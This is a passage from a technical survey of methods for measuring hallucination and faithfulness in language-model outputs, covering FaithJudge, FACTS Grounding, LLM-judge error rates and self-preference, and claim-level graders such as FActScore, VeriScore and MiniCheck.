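To test the method, Tamber and colleagues showed the judge nine of the ten annotated summaries of each passage and asked about the tenth. With OpenAI's o3-mini at its high reasoning setting as the judge, balanced accuracy was 84.0%. The same model without examples reached 68.8%, the best result among the earlier methods. The first figure comes from these verdicts:

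| Human label | Judged faithful | Judged hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 176 | 27 |
| Unwanted | 74 | 322 |
| Benign | 50 | 34 |
| Questionable | 29 | 38 |

The 84.0% is calculated from only the first two rows. The judge still passed 74 of the 396 summaries with unwanted hallucinations, or 19%, and rejected 27 of the 203 consistent ones, or 13%. In a separate test in which benign and questionable summaries counted as hallucinated, examples raised balanced accuracy from 65.2% to 77.6%.

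Both figures in each comparison come from the same judge model, so a stronger model cannot explain the gain. As Tamber and colleagues added more examples, the judge caught more hallucinations while its false alarms rose only slightly. On RAGTruth, FaithJudge improved balanced accuracy from 80.3% to 84.9% for summaries, from 81.6% to 85.4% for answers to questions, and from 75.1% to 85.1% for descriptions of businesses written from JSON records.

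Much of the advantage probably comes from knowing where other models went wrong on the same article. This suits a leaderboard, where every new model summarises the same texts, but a company with a new document has no annotated summaries of it. The test also used models from the same period as those in the examples. Newer models may make different mistakes, which would make the old annotations less helpful.

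FaithJudge's ranking of the ten FaithBench models was closer to the human ranking than the existing leaderboard's was. Of the 45 pairs of models, FaithJudge put six in the wrong order and the existing leaderboard put 16. Bao and colleagues had considered the leaderboard's ranking a generally good match for the human one. In their published version of the leaderboard's ranking, only five pairs are out of order when all three kinds of hallucination are counted, so the result seems to depend on which version of the leaderboard one uses and how one combines the annotators' labels.

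The choice of judge affects the rates more than the ranking. Tamber and colleagues had three models judge one another's answers, and their own, on 511 tasks. Gemini 2.0 Flash flagged 29 of o3-mini's responses as hallucinated (6%), o3-mini itself flagged 64 (13%), and Llama 4 Maverick flagged 94 (18%). A hallucination rate therefore means little without the name of the judge. All three judges still ranked Llama 4 Maverick last and disagreed only about which of the other two was best.

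### Whether reasoning makes summaries less faithful

The poor results of strong reasoning models in November 2025 have at least two possible explanations. The models may add more content that the article does not support, or they may draw valid inferences that HHEM wrongly rejects. Vectara had earlier reported that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3. Both have the same base model, so this is a closer comparison than one between models from different companies. But if the same grader produced both rates, we still can't tell which explanation is right.

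The low rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite limits the second explanation. HHEM flagged only 3.3% of that model's summaries, so at most 3.3% were false alarms. If false alarms were equally common for Gemini 3 Pro, they would account for at most 3.3 of its 13.6 percentage points, and the rest would be real faults. For false alarms to explain most of the difference, HHEM would have to flag faithful summaries by Gemini 3 Pro several times as often. That could happen if Flash-Lite stays close to the article's wording and Gemini 3 Pro rephrases and infers more.

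FaithBench shows how much a ranking can depend on whether harmless additions count as hallucinations. When only unwanted hallucinations counted, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for third among the ten models, ahead of the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. When benign and questionable ones also counted, it fell to seventh, two places behind Llama. For 21% of Claude's summaries, the worst fault was a benign one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was not a reasoning model, but a reasoning model that adds true background or spells out implications would lose places in the same way. Both violate the leaderboard's prompt, even though an implication that follows from the article is faithful to it, unlike true background from elsewhere.

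Longer summaries could also raise a model's rate, for the same reason that longer articles do. Vectara publishes average summary lengths, which allow a rough check, but average length doesn't show how many claims a summary makes or how much of it is copied.

Reasoning models did well in the FaithJudge ranking from May 2025. The table shows four models' overall rates and their rates on the 222 summarisation tasks alone.

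| Model | Reasoning model | All tasks | Summaries only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 7.6% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | No | 10.2% | 14.0% |
| o3-mini, high setting | Yes | 12.5% | 16.7% |
| GPT-4o | No | 15.9% | 19.8% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro led overall because of the business descriptions, where it had 6 hallucinated responses and Gemini 2.0 Flash had 20. The two were nearly level on summaries. Because o3-mini was the judge, its own result calls for some caution, but there is no obvious reason it would favour Gemini 2.5 Pro.

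The ranking covers older models and shorter articles and uses a different grader, so it doesn't contradict Gemini 3 Pro's result. It is still evidence against a general rule that reasoning makes summaries less faithful. To find out what happened with Gemini 3 Pro, Vectara could have people check a sample of the summaries that HHEM flagged and label each one by whether the article contradicts it, fails to support it or in fact implies it.

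## FACTS Grounding: long answers graded by a panel of language models

Vectara's leaderboard covers only summaries and uses one trained classifier. In December 2024, Google introduced a benchmark with more varied tasks and a panel of LLM judges. Its announcement, Google DeepMind's *FACTS Grounding* (2024), describes 1,719 examples, each with a document, a request that needs a long answer, and an instruction to use only the document. The judges decide whether each response is faithful to the document, or "grounded" in Google's terms.

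### The task and the score

In *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2024) explain that contractors wrote the requests about documents from the web, mostly on medicine, law, technology and finance. The documents average 2,500 tokens, and the longest have 32,000, or roughly 20,000 words. In about three in five requests, the model must find facts, or find and summarise them. The team removed requests that needed creativity, mathematics or expert knowledge.

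In one example, the document is a French hospital's study of pregnancy in women aged 40 and over, and the user asks for the outcomes for three kinds of complications. In another, the instruction also requires exactly three bullet points under each heading, which a script could check.

Scoring has three steps:

1. Each judge decides whether the response sufficiently addresses the request. In the original version, the benchmark disqualifies a response only if every judge says that it does not.
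2. Each judge compares the response with the document and passes or fails it as a whole. One unfaithful claim is enough for a fail. Greetings and other sentences that make no factual claim don't count.
3. A judge's score for a model is the share of responses that it passes, with disqualified responses counted as fails. The model's final score is the average of the judges' scores.

With two judges, a response that only one passes earns half a point. Longer answers have more chances to fail, as with Vectara's summaries.

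### Disqualifying evasive answers

Without the disqualification step, a model could score well by saying very little. In an example from Jacovi and colleagues, the document is a company's annual financial report, and the user asks for the main reasons revenue fell in the third quarter. The response is "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." This is faithful to the report, but it gives none of the reasons, so the judges disqualify it.

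The disqualification step catches only some of these evasive responses. Jacovi and colleagues tested it on 450 labelled responses, and the error rates they report fit a set with 150 evasive responses and 300 adequate ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed 94 of the 150, Gemini 1.5 Pro missed 111 and GPT-4o missed 121. All three had to agree to disqualify a response, so the panel must have missed at least 121, or 81%. The same rule means that it wrongly disqualified at most 16 of the 300 adequate responses.

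The team chose this lenient rule so that the benchmark would mainly measure faithfulness. Disqualification lowered final scores by 1% to 5% and moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second. A model can probably still raise its score by being vague, and the benchmark does not measure how many of the relevant facts an adequate answer includes.

### Version 2 and its scores

Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues presented a second version in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (December 2025). They kept the same examples, replaced the three original judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, and slightly revised the judges' prompt. The table shows some of the scores, with 95% confidence intervals.

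| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 ± 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 ± 2.1 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 ± 2.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 ± 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1 ± 3.3 |
| Grok 4 | 54.7 ± 2.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0 ± 2.3 |
| o3 | 36.2 ± 2.2 |
| o4-mini | 29.3 ± 3.0 |

These scores predate all models released in 2026. As on Vectara's leaderboard, Gemini 3 Pro did worse than some older and smaller models. It still had the best average across Google's four FACTS benchmarks, which also test answers about images, answers from memory and answers found by searching the web.

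The top score in version 1 was 83.6%, for an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash. Version 2 uses much stricter judges, so its lower scores don't mean that newer models are less faithful.

### How often the judges are wrong

Cheng and colleagues compared several judges with human ratings of 320 responses. The percentages they report fit a set of 252 faithful responses and 68 unfaithful ones. GPT-5's recall of 72.62%, for example, means it passed 183 of the 252 faithful responses. Its precision of 89.27% means it passed 205 responses in all, 22 of them unfaithful. The table gives the counts for the judges of both versions, and for GPT-5 with the old prompt.

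| Judge | Prompt | Faithful responses passed (of 252) | Unfaithful responses passed (of 68) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Old | 249 | 58 | 80.9% |
| GPT-4o | Old | 223 | 48 | 75.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Old | 198 | 49 | 67.8% |
| GPT-5 | Old | 234 | 49 | 79.1% |
| GPT-5 | New | 183 | 22 | 71.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | New | 210 | 35 | 75.9% |

Human raters judged 79% of these responses faithful. Their average score would have been 86% with the old panel and is 70% with the new one. Changing the judges and the prompt can therefore lower the score of the same responses by 16 percentage points.

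The new judges still make many mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 51% of the unfaithful responses and failed 17% of the faithful ones. GPT-5 passed 32% of the unfaithful responses and failed 27% of the faithful ones. A program that passed everything would be 79% accurate, which is higher than either judge. Cheng and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing judges on macro-F1, on which the two new judges each score about 65% and the program that passes everything would score 44%.

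The prompt's wording matters as much as the choice of model. With the revised prompt, GPT-5 passed 27 fewer unfaithful responses but also 51 fewer faithful ones. Jacovi and colleagues found even larger effects when they tried seven prompts for version 1 on a different test set. GPT-4o passed 94% of the unfaithful responses when it gave one verdict on each whole response.

With another prompt, GPT-4o had to label each sentence as supported, unsupported, contradictory or needing no support, and quote the passage that supports it. It passed 32% of the unfaithful responses. Adding a check of each sentence against its quoted passage lowered this to 18%, but GPT-4o then failed 39% of the faithful responses.

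### Correcting a measured score

If a judge's error rates are known, one can estimate the true share of faithful responses from the share that the judge passes. Let θ be the true share and *p* the share passed. Let *q*₁ be the probability that the judge passes a faithful response and *q*₀ the probability that it fails an unfaithful one. The judge passes some responses of each kind, so:

*p* = *q*₁θ + (1 − *q*₀)(1 − θ)

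Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives in this way:

θ = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

For Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, *q*₁ is 210/252, or 0.833, and *q*₀ is 33/68, or 0.485. If it passes 70% of a model's responses, the estimated share that is faithful is 0.185/0.319, or 58%. If it passes 74%, the estimate is 71%. A measured gap of 4 points corresponds to a true gap of about 13 because this judge passes faithful responses only 32 points more often than unfaithful ones.

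With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, the measured score is too high when fewer than about 76% of the responses are faithful and too low when more are. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes the same pattern for a hypothetical judge with error rates of 30% and 10%, with the switch at 75%.

The correction also magnifies uncertainty. The variance of the estimate grows with 1/*J*², where *J* is *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes from earlier work in epidemiology. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, *J* is 0.32, so the correction roughly triples the margin of error, even if the judge's error rates are known exactly. The false-acceptance rate is itself uncertain because it comes from only 68 responses. The judge wrongly accepted 35 of them, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 40% to 63%. A measured 70% implies a true 69%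 if the false-acceptance rate is 40%, but a true 34% if it is 63%.

A more basic problem is that the formula is valid only if the judges' error rates are the same for every model they grade, and the published scores suggest they are not. On average, the two judges of version 2 passed 78% of the faithful responses and 42% of the unfaithful ones. With these rates, the formula converts Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 74.2% to a true share of 90% faithful responses, and Gemini 3 Pro's 69.0% to 75%. But a model that never wrote a faithful response should still score about 42%, and o3 and o4-mini scored only 36.2% and 29.3%, so the formula gives both a negative share of faithful responses.

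Disqualified responses and chance in the small test set could each explain part of this. The judges probably also catch a larger share of the errors that o3 and o4-mini make than of the errors in the test set. The corrected figures for the two Gemini models are therefore unreliable too.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* warns that correcting different models' scores with the same judge error rates can reverse a comparison. Suppose 70% of model A's responses and 65% of model B's are faithful. Suppose also that Gemini 2.5 Flash passes 51% of A's unfaithful responses, as in the test, but 60% of B's because B's errors are harder to notice. The measured scores are then 73.8% for A and 75.2% for B. Correcting both with the rates from the test gives 70% for A and 74% for B, which widens B's false lead from 1.4 points to 4.4.

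A safer method is to have people label a sample of each model's responses and calculate separate error rates. However, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) cites a 2025 proof by Dorner and colleagues that when a judge is no more capable than the model it grades, no correction method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

### Whether judges favour their own family

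The four highest scores in version 2 belong to models from Google and OpenAI, which also made the two judges. The original panel had a third judge, a Claude model, so each of the three companies whose models Google tested had one judge.

Jacovi and colleagues found that the original judges rated their own responses 3.23% higher on average than those of other models. That could reflect quality rather than favouritism, since the judges were among the stronger models tested. A fairer comparison uses only the published scores that the three judge models gave themselves and one another. Before disqualification, these averaged 82.9% for a judge's own responses and 80.9% for the other two models' responses. Each judge and each model has equal weight in both averages, so neither a lenient judge nor a strong model can explain the 2-point gap.

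*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading the simpler comparison can be. Judges from four open model families chose the better of two responses to general requests. No judge saw its own responses, so a larger or smaller model represented its family. The Qwen judge supported Qwen's responses 16 points more than other families' responses, while the Yi judge showed no preference for Yi's. But Qwen's responses were the strongest and Yi's the weakest. When the researchers instead compared how different judges treated the same family's responses, Qwen and Yi each received 7.6 points more support from their own family's judge than from the other judges. The difference was 8.4 points for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama.

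More recent models also show self-preference. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without being told who wrote them. For each answer, Ansari and colleagues calculated:

bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the answer's own model

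The bias is how many places higher a model ranks its own answer than the other judges do on average. If the model places its answer second and the others place it fourth on average, the bias is 2. All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. Naming the models that wrote the answers reduced the bias by 0.09 places. In simulated conversations with patients, the bias was between 0.53 and 0.62 places.

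These judges chose between answers on overall quality without a source document, so the results may not carry over to FACTS Grounding. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) ran a test closer to FACTS Grounding in *Play Favorites*. Nine models rated 5,364 responses on six qualities, including faithfulness, and three people rated each response on the same scales. The paper estimates how much higher a judge rates its own responses than other responses that people rated equally good.

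GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own responses and those of other models in their families. The effects were small, around 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the difference between these two models' scores was also small. For most judges, the bias was weaker in summarisation than in open-ended questions. Llama 3 8B graded its own responses more harshly on faithfulness than those of other models. Spiliopoulou and colleagues caution that the summarisation datasets are older, so the judges may have seen them in training.

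Familiar wording is a likely cause of the bias. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, judges assigned about twice the probability per token to text from their own family as to other text. Accounting for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%, though that doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) removed wording as a cue by having ten models judge sets of story constraints that they and the other models had selected from a shared list. Self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know who had made the selection. It returned when a selection was labelled as their own, even if the label was false. FACTS Grounding judges read ordinary prose, so hiding the writer's name does not remove this bias.

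A judge's apparent preference for one model can also be leniency. In the pilot study *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.10 higher than another model when a Haiku model was the judge. The stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 found many more added claims in both models' answers, and under its judging the difference was −0.02, indistinguishable from zero. There were only 30 test cases, but the result shows how a ranking can depend on one weak judge.

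### True claims that the document does not contain

A judge may also accept an unsupported claim because it matches what the judge learned in training. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) includes a news article reporting that the golfer Jack Nicklaus became the youngest person to wear a green jacket in 1963. A summary said he had won the Masters Tournament. Golf fans know that the winner receives a green jacket, but the article does not mention this.

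Ding and colleagues call such sentences "out-dependent", meaning that the document alone does not imply them, but the document and outside knowledge together do. Two annotators labelled 2,044 sentences from 412 summaries, using web pages as evidence for the outside knowledge. About 9% of the sentences were out-dependent, and about 15% were contradicted or fabricated.

GPT-5 and four other LLM judges received these definitions but missed most out-dependent sentences. When GPT-5 had access to the annotators' web pages, it usually labelled these sentences as faithful. On its own, GPT-5 did better on plainly unfaithful sentences. It caught 71% of them, and 70% of the sentences it flagged were unfaithful. These figures may slightly overstate GPT-5's accuracy, because Ding and colleagues had used it and other models to find possible mistakes in the human labels.

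Whether a judge should fail the sentence about the Masters depends on how strictly one reads the instruction to use only the document. One of the prompts for version 1 of FACTS Grounding included an instruction not to use world knowledge "unless it is truly trivial", which leaves the judge to decide what counts as trivial. The claim is unsupported under the definition of faithfulness used here.

What a judge learned in training can also make it reject a faithful answer. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave 13 judges a question, a reference answer and a response to grade, then replaced the reference with a wrong answer. In one case, they replaced the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon with Joyce John II, who is not a footballer. The judge should then pass a response that names John and fail one that names Buffon.

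The table shows accuracy on questions from SciQ, a set of science questions, when the replacement was a random answer of the same type.

| Judge | Original reference | Replaced reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-30B with reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

Half of the responses matched the replacement reference, so a judge that rejected everything would score 50%. Lee and colleagues found that accuracy fell most on these matching responses, so GPT-4o seems to have erred mostly by rejecting responses it should have accepted. When the replacement was more plausible, GPT-4o's accuracy was 77.1%. Detailed instructions, worked examples and requests to reason step by step did not solve the problem.

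The references in this test were short answers rather than long documents. Still, the results suggest that GPT-5 is a better choice than GPT-4o for grading answers about a document that is outdated or mistaken. They don't show that GPT-5 will reject true claims that are missing from the document, because a judge can follow the source when it conflicts with common knowledge and still fill gaps in the source from memory. Accepting such claims is the error that Ding and colleagues observed.

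### What a panel can and cannot fix

Averaging the scores of several judges reduces the effect of any one judge's bias towards its own model family. Suppose each judge passes 6 percentage points more of its own family's responses than a neutral judge would. In the original panel of three, Gemini, GPT and Claude models would each gain 2 points, so their order would stay the same. In the new panel of two, Gemini and GPT models would gain 3 points, while Claude and Grok models would gain nothing. This 3-point advantage would explain less than half of the 6.9-point gap between Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, but it could easily change the order of models with closer scores.

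Other studies also find that a panel's make-up matters. Awuni and colleagues report that changing it altered 18.5% of the outcomes of their paired comparisons, relative to a panel that weighted every model family equally. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) compared three commercial products that answer from retrieved documents. It found that a judge favoured its own family, and that the tie-break in a panel drawn from several families corrected this.

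A panel helps much less with errors that its judges share. Kohli had nine judges from seven families label 1,000 pairs of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neutral. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 people. If the judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, a panel of *k* judges is worth this many independent votes:

*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

The correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 1/0.391, or 2.6. If the errors of the two FACTS Grounding judges are equally correlated, the pair is equivalent to 1.4 independent judges.

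The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 68% for the average one. On a similar dataset, the best judge scored 84.2% and the panel 77.7%. A panel is therefore a reasonable choice when nobody knows which judge is best, but using human labels to find the best judge may help more than adding judges. Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree, so accuracy should be higher on clearer cases.

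FACTS Grounding averages its judges' scores instead of taking a vote, so errors that both judges make carry over fully into the final score. A stricter rule would pass only the responses that both judges accept. In the test of 320 responses, it would have passed at most 22 of the 68 unfaithful ones, but it would also have failed at least 69 of the 252 faithful ones.

Another option is to send disagreements to a person, but this misses the cases where the judges agree and are wrong. Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 pairs and wrong on 9% of them, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all make the same mistake. People should also check a sample of the unanimous verdicts.

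## FActScore and its successors: checking an answer claim by claim

A response with one unfaithful claim and a response with twenty both fail FACTS Grounding, and the verdict doesn't show where the mistakes are. Other graders split the output into claims, check each one and report the share that the source supports. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) presents the best-known method of this kind and tests it on biographies written by language models.

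### How the score works

The general procedure has five steps:

1. Split the output into claims.
2. Rewrite each claim so that a reader can understand it alone, for example by replacing "she" with a name.
3. Find the passages in the source that bear on the claim.
4. Decide whether those passages support the claim.
5. Divide the number of supported claims by the number of all claims.

If *y* is a response, *A* its list of claims and *C* the source, the score is:

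f(*y*) = (1/|*A*|) Σₐ 1[*a* is supported by *C*]

The sum runs over every claim *a* in *A*, and the bracket is 1 if the claim is supported and 0 otherwise. A model's FActScore is the average of f over the prompts it answers.

Suppose the source is a fuller report of the drug trial: "The trial enrolled 400 adults at six hospitals in Norway. Half received the drug and half a placebo. On the drug, 40 patients improved; on placebo, 38 did." A model summarises it in three sentences: "The trial enrolled 400 adults at six Norwegian hospitals. Half of them received the drug. It cured 40 of them."

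Step 2 turns the last sentence into "The drug cured 40 patients in the trial." The source reports only that they improved, so this claim is unsupported. The score depends on how the grader splits the text:

| Split | Supported | All claims | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One claim per sentence | 2 | 3 | 67% |
| First sentence split into four (400 participants, adults, six hospitals, Norway) | 5 | 6 | 83% |
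| The same, plus "There was a trial" and "The trial tested a drug" | 7 | 8 | 88% |
| First sentence split into four, last into two ("The drug cured patients", "The number cured was 40") | 5 | 7 | 71% |

The summary and its one error are the same in every row. A rule that rejects any output with an unsupported claim would reject the summary each time, but it would not show how much of the summary is wrong. None of the four scores reflects the missing placebo result, because the formula has no term for coverage.

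No natural rule determines how finely to split an answer into claims. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, give the example of a sentence about a plastic bag ban in California and New York. The sentence contains one claim about each state, but a grader could also extract "California exists". Scores are therefore comparable only when they come from the same splitting method.

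### FActScore's test on biographies

Min and colleagues asked three commercial systems for biographies of 183 people and checked them against Wikipedia. InstructGPT and ChatGPT wrote from memory, while PerplexityAI searched the web. For the first two, the score measures how much of the writing Wikipedia supports, not how faithful it is to a text the model received. This is closer to a test of correctness.

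Freelancers corrected a machine-made list of claims for each biography, then labelled every claim as supported, not supported or irrelevant. The average biography had between 26 and 41 claims, depending on the system, and cost about $4 to check. Judging each claim separately was more precise than judging whole sentences, since 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims.

InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI 71.5%. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. Irrelevant claims counted against a system, and they lowered PerplexityAI's score more than unsupported ones did, because it often copied search results that had little to do with the person. The score leaves out the 14.2% of prompts that ChatGPT declined, so a model can raise its score by answering only when the subject is easy.

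To avoid paying people for every new test, Min and colleagues built an automatic version that retrieves Wikipedia passages for each claim and asks a language model whether the claim is true. They report an error rate below 2%, but this is the difference between the automatic and human scores, not the share of claims the grader gets wrong. Wrongly accepted claims and wrongly rejected ones can cancel out. Labelling InstructGPT's claims at random would give a score of 50%, which is only 7.5 points from the human score of 42.5%.

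Keeping the error below 2% also requires choosing the right version of the estimator for each system. One version was off by 1.4 points for InstructGPT and 0.4 for ChatGPT, but by 9.9 for PerplexityAI. Another, which used ChatGPT as the grader, was off by only 0.8 for PerplexityAI, but by 5.1 for InstructGPT and 6.8 for ChatGPT. ChatGPT was better at judging individual claims, but most of its mistakes were accepting false claims, so they added up instead of canceling out. A grader that estimates the average score accurately can therefore be a poor choice for finding the errors in a single document.

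The method assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that every claim matters equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. These assumptions roughly hold for biographies checked against Wikipedia. Even so, when Min and colleagues examined 30 PerplexityAI claims labelled unsupported, they found that five were subjective and three were mislabelled.

### Which sentences contain claims to check

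Most answers are less factual than a biography because they also contain advice, opinions and comparisons, which a search of Wikipedia can neither confirm nor refute. FActScore and SAFE, a successor that uses Google Search as its source, extract claims from these too. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) shows that SAFE can also count one piece of information several times. From a sentence about Longwood House, SAFE extracted four overlapping claims, starting with "Longwood House is a place."

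VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, meaning those that describe one event or state and include the details, such as time and place, that identify it. The extraction model receives each sentence with up to three sentences before it and one after, so it can replace pronouns while extracting claims. When three raters compared lists of claims from the two methods, they preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgments. VeriScore extracted only 0.03 claims per sentence from short stories, compared with 2.08 from biographies.

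VeriScore also uses Google Search, which makes its "unsupported" label harder to interpret. Song and colleagues had people check 320 claims against up to ten search results each. The results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 3% and left the rest undecided. VeriScore labels both contradicted and undecided claims "unsupported", so a claim with that label may be invented or may be a true statement that the search missed.

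To stop models from scoring well with very short answers, VeriScore combines precision with a kind of recall. If *S* is the number of supported claims and *T* the number of all claims, then:

P = *S*/*T*, R = min(*S*/*K*, 1), F1@K = 2PR/(P + R)

*K* is the number of claims expected of a good answer. If *K* is 20, an answer with a single supported claim has perfect precision but scores only 0.10, while an answer with 16 supported claims out of 20 scores 0.80. Any 20 supported claims earn full marks on R, even if they omit the essential ones. Min and colleagues cite a biography of Mary I of England that makes accurate statements but leaves out how she returned to the line of succession.

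The choice of *K* is also somewhat arbitrary. Song and colleagues set it to the median number of claims extracted from all the models' answers, while *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which uses VeriScore with GPT-5, sets it to the median number of supported claims. If these medians were 20 and 12, an answer with 12 supported claims out of 15 would score 0.69 with the first *K* and 0.89 with the second.

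Metropolitansky and Larson's method, Claimify, does more to work out what each sentence means. A language model first removes anything unverifiable, then looks for sentences with more than one reading. For example, a sentence that credits AI with advances in energy and farming at two companies could mean that both advances happened at both companies, or that one happened at each. If the context doesn't show which reading is meant, Claimify discards the whole sentence. Finally, it splits the remaining sentences into claims, with any inferred context in square brackets.

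Missing context can reverse a verdict. In one example, John Smith defends government regulation on a podcast about electric vehicles. If the extracted claim is only that he supports government regulation, a search may find evidence that he opposes it in healthcare, and the grader will reject an accurate sentence.

Metropolitansky and Larson used GPT-4o to run four extraction methods on answers from Microsoft Copilot and compared the results. One of them, DnD, splits sentences and adds context in a single prompt. Three people had marked which sentences in the answers contained factual claims.

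| Method | Sentences with claims that it used | Sentences without claims that it skipped | Verifiable details covered | Extracted claims that follow from the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 93.9% | 88.3% | 87.6% | 99.0% |
| VeriScore | 67.8% | 97.9% | 56.1% | 99.2% |
| SAFE | 99.5% | 6.5% | 87.4% | 96.6% |
| DnD | 99.6% | 2.7% | 92.2% | 89.1% |

SAFE and DnD extracted something from almost every sentence, whether or not it contained a claim. DnD produced 27,717 claims in this comparison, while VeriScore produced 7,420 and covered little more than half of the verifiable details. A false detail that no extracted claim includes cannot lower the score, so VeriScore can miss errors. About one in nine of DnD's claims did not follow from the answer, so a grader would be checking statements the answer never made.

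Claimify has the best balance, though its developers designed the comparison. GPT-4o also made the judgments in the last two columns. Manual checks of small samples mostly matched its judgments. For example, they matched on 75 of 80 judgments about whether a claim followed from the answer.

### Cheap verification with small models

Checking claims one at a time is expensive. A biography with 26 to 41 claims needs 130 to 205 comparisons if the grader checks each claim against five passages. *MiniCheck* (2024) introduced small models that make these comparisons at a fraction of the cost of a large model.

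The difficulty in training a small model is that support for a claim is often spread over several sentences. Standard entailment data contain few such cases, so MiniCheck's developers generated their own:

1. GPT-3.5 splits a claim written by a person into single facts.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support the fact only in combination.
3. GPT-4 writes a document that conveys all these sentences but does not state the conclusion.
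4. GPT-4 writes more documents, each without one of the sentences, and checks that the fact no longer follows from what remains.

The earlier example "On placebo, 38 patients improved" follows only from "The second group received a placebo" and "Of its 200 members, 38 improved" together. Without the first sentence, the document still mentions 38 patients who improved but no longer shows that they were on placebo. A model has to combine the two sentences to label the document correctly both with and without the first one.

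A second method uses real documents, so that not all the training text is synthetic. GPT-4 summarises part of a document in one sentence, and the developers then delete the document's sentences one by one. After each deletion, GPT-4 checks which facts in the summary the remaining text supports. Together, the two methods produced 14,000 examples. The best MiniCheck model, which has 770 million parameters, also trained on 21,000 examples from an existing entailment dataset.

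To test it, the developers combined ten human-labelled datasets into a benchmark called LLM-AggreFact. It covers summaries, answers based on retrieved documents, and claims checked against documents found afterwards. The table gives average balanced accuracy and the cost of grading the 13,000 test examples.

| Grader | Balanced accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 75.3% | $107 |
| MiniCheck, 770 million parameters | 74.7% | $0.24 |
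| Claude 3 Opus | 74.1% | $165 |
| AlignScore | 70.4% | $0.20 |

MiniCheck nearly matched the best large models of early 2024 at less than 1/400 of GPT-4's cost. Its accuracy ranged from 86.2% on one dataset to 59.0% on answers to experts' questions, where no grader exceeded 60%.

MiniCheck judges whole sentences. In its developers' tests, first splitting each sentence into two to four facts raised GPT-4's accuracy by only 0.3 points while doubling its cost, and lowered MiniCheck's accuracy by 1.4 points. Splitting also lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on most of the datasets that Tamber and colleagues used. It can still help a grader find the right passages, and it shows a reviewer which part of a sentence is wrong.

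### Splitting compared with judging the whole response

A 2026 system did benefit from splitting, but its developers compared it with graders that judged the whole response at once. HallDetect, which Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, present, runs on a single consumer graphics card. A compressed language model with seven to nine billion parameters copies out the claims in the response. The software also divides the source into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 parts, which gives up to 31 overlapping chunks. An entailment classifier then compares each claim with every chunk:

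score(*c*) = maxₖ P(entailment | *k*, *c*) − maxₖ P(contradiction | *k*, *c*)

Here *c* is a claim and *k* a chunk, and the two maxima may come from different chunks. If any claim scores zero or less, HallDetect flags the response. Otherwise it takes the geometric mean of the scores and flags the response if the mean is 0.5 or lower.

The table shows F1 for detecting unfaithful responses. The whole-response grader applies the same classifier to the full source and full response together. HallDetect's score is a range because Oukelmoun and colleagues tried three models for extracting claims.

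| Test set | Whole response | HallDetect |
|---|---|---|
| QAGS, news summaries | 0.638 | 0.734–0.771 |
| FalseSum, summaries with planted errors | 0.465 | 0.678–0.731 |
| PubMedQA, biomedical answers | 0.429 | 0.455–0.672 |
| TofuEval, dialogue summaries | 0.286 | 0.333–0.362 |

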